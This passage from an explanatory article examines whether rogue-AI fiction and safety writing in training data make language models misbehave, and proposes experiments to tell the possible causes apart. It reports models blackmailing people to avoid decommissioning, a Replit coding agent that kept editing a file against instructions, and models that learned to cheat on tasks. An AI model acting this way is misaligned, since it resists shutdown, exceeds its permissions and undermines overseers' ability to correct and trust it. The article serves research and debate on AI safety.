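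One side experiment tested fiction alone, but only fiction that showed good behaviour. The team inserted friendly AIs into out-of-copyright novels, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion on his travels. They also tried 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being whose name was a special symbol. Both collections did much worse than the documents written for particular dilemmas. Novels are mostly scenery, plot and other characters, and a small model may be unable to apply lessons from Huckleberry Finn's travels to a task such as designing its successor. Anthropic had better results with stories, but it used larger models and fiction based on a detailed account of how an AI should behave.

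### Reasons for doubt

The question about designing a successor came from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI faces that choice. Some readers told the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote it, that publishing the scenario might help bring about what it described. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before either of the 2026 studies, that pretraining has much less influence on a model's values than post-training.

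The group's main example is Claude, which behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be rather than like the Terminator. Claude also seems to share its makers' interest in animal welfare, which is rare among fictional robots. The group also expects long practice on hard problems to produce a drive to succeed and gain power, even if the problems are harmless. It cites a coding agent at the software company Replit that kept trying different ways to edit a file after people had told it not to and then blocked its access.

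In an earlier Anthropic experiment, models trained on false reports of Claude cheating on tasks became more likely to cheat. AI Futures Project points out that even simple post-training removed most of the effect. The newer results only partly support this. In the Tice study, the benefit of good examples survived post-training, as did the harm from bad examples added late. But that study's safety training mostly targeted dangerous requests and offensive language, so it was not a strong attempt to correct the behaviour that the questions measured.

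The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic concluded that Claude fell back on what it learned in pretraining where its safety training had gaps, which could hardly happen if post-training had settled everything. But Anthropic's remedy was better training after the main stage of pretraining, and the forecasters think this later training mostly decides a model's values.

The forecasters also argue that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and Tice's results support them. Each of Tice's mixes contained about 5.5 billion tokens of artificial documents, roughly as much text as 40,000 novels. Spreading that many bad examples through training raised the rate of misaligned choices by at most six points. Turner likewise added a note to his essay saying that people should change how they train AI and leave human conversations alone. Companies can filter the text, label stories about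 harmful AIs as bad examples, or add better ones. Each option has drawbacks. For instance, researchers who want to use one AI to check another may need it to understand how AIs go wrong.

Some people think stories about rogue AI have little to do with how models misbehave. A science fiction writer who commented on the article in Transformer argued that AIs misbehave in fiction and in reality for the same reason, instrumental convergence. The blackmail tests provide some support. In one run, a model assigned to serve American interests reasoned that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could not serve those interests afterward. A reader of Turner's essay similarly expected that a sufficiently capable AI would rediscover such tactics even if its developers had removed every example.

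However, a model's reasoning cannot settle the question, because the training text includes many AIs and philosophers that reason the same way. The effect of the name "Claude" is a better clue. In the same situation and with the same assigned goal, the model behaved worse under another name, which the goal alone would not predict. The goal-based explanation therefore works only if training also gave Claude other values, and the model relied on them less when playing somebody else. That is a reasonable assumption, and it does not depend on the model having learned from science fiction.

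Tice's results are also hard to explain by goals alone, since all four models faced the same tempting options but their share of misaligned choices ranged from 9 to 51 per cent. But these small models were mostly predicting what an AI would do. They were probably not capable enough to work out why survival would be useful, so we can't infer from them how a much stronger planner would behave if it were trained on harmless text.

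Other critics object to the tests. A comment on *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment* cites the blogger nostalgebraist, who criticised the blackmail scenario as "too story-like and fake". The scenario does include an affair, a deadline and a convenient secret. If a model blackmails someone because the scene resembles a thriller, the blackmail rate in that scene is weak evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary office work.

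This criticism counts against the 96 per cent figure, but it fits the proposed mechanism well, since Anthropic says the model took the test for the start of a drama. The criticism also offers little reassurance if real situations sometimes resemble a thriller, as they can when a company replaces software or an employee has an affair. The July incident is harder to explain this way, because its agents had a list of technical tasks and no villain.

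### An experiment that could tell them apart

The essay on misgeneralization proposes a first test that needs few resources. Researchers would describe an AI that is about to be replaced, using either dramatic or everyday language, and ask a model either to write a science fiction story about it or to predict realistically what would happen. If dramatic language led to more misbehaviour even in the realistic predictions, the model would be applying expectations from fiction to the real world. The essay acknowledges that this tests what a model writes about a hypothetical AI, not how the model itself would behave.

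A stronger experiment would train three models that differ only in their training text. One would be trained without stories about rogue AIs, one without news and safety research, and one with all of these. Neutral text would replace what was removed, and all three models would get the same post-training. Researchers would then run the blackmail test in its original form and in two variants. One variant would describe the same events in plain office language. The other would tell the model that its replacement will pursue the same goal equally well, so the model's survival no longer helps achieve that goal.

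The table shows what should happen to the blackmail rate if a single cause were responsible.

| Cause | Remove rogue-AI stories | Remove AI research and news | Use plain language | Replacement has the same goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about AI | Falls | Little change | Probably falls | Little change |
| Research and news about AI | Little change | Falls | Little change | Little change |
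| Drama in general, including thrillers about people | Little change | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Reasoning from the assigned goal | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls |

Sorting the text would be difficult, because newspaper articles about AI often mention the Terminator and safety researchers sometimes write fiction. Cost is less of an obstacle for small models. Each of Tice's training runs used about 20,000 hours of time on high-end chips, so the three models would need about 60,000. But models of that size can't manage an email account well enough to take the blackmail test, and training three much larger ones from scratch would be very expensive.

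The late-training results suggest a cheaper version of the experiment. Researchers could make three copies of a large model near the end of its pretraining, then train one on half a billion tokens of rogue-AI fiction, another on the same amount of safety research, and the third on the same amount of crime fiction about people. This would show how strongly each kind of text can affect a capable model, but not how much of the models' blackmail in 2025 came from text they had already seen.
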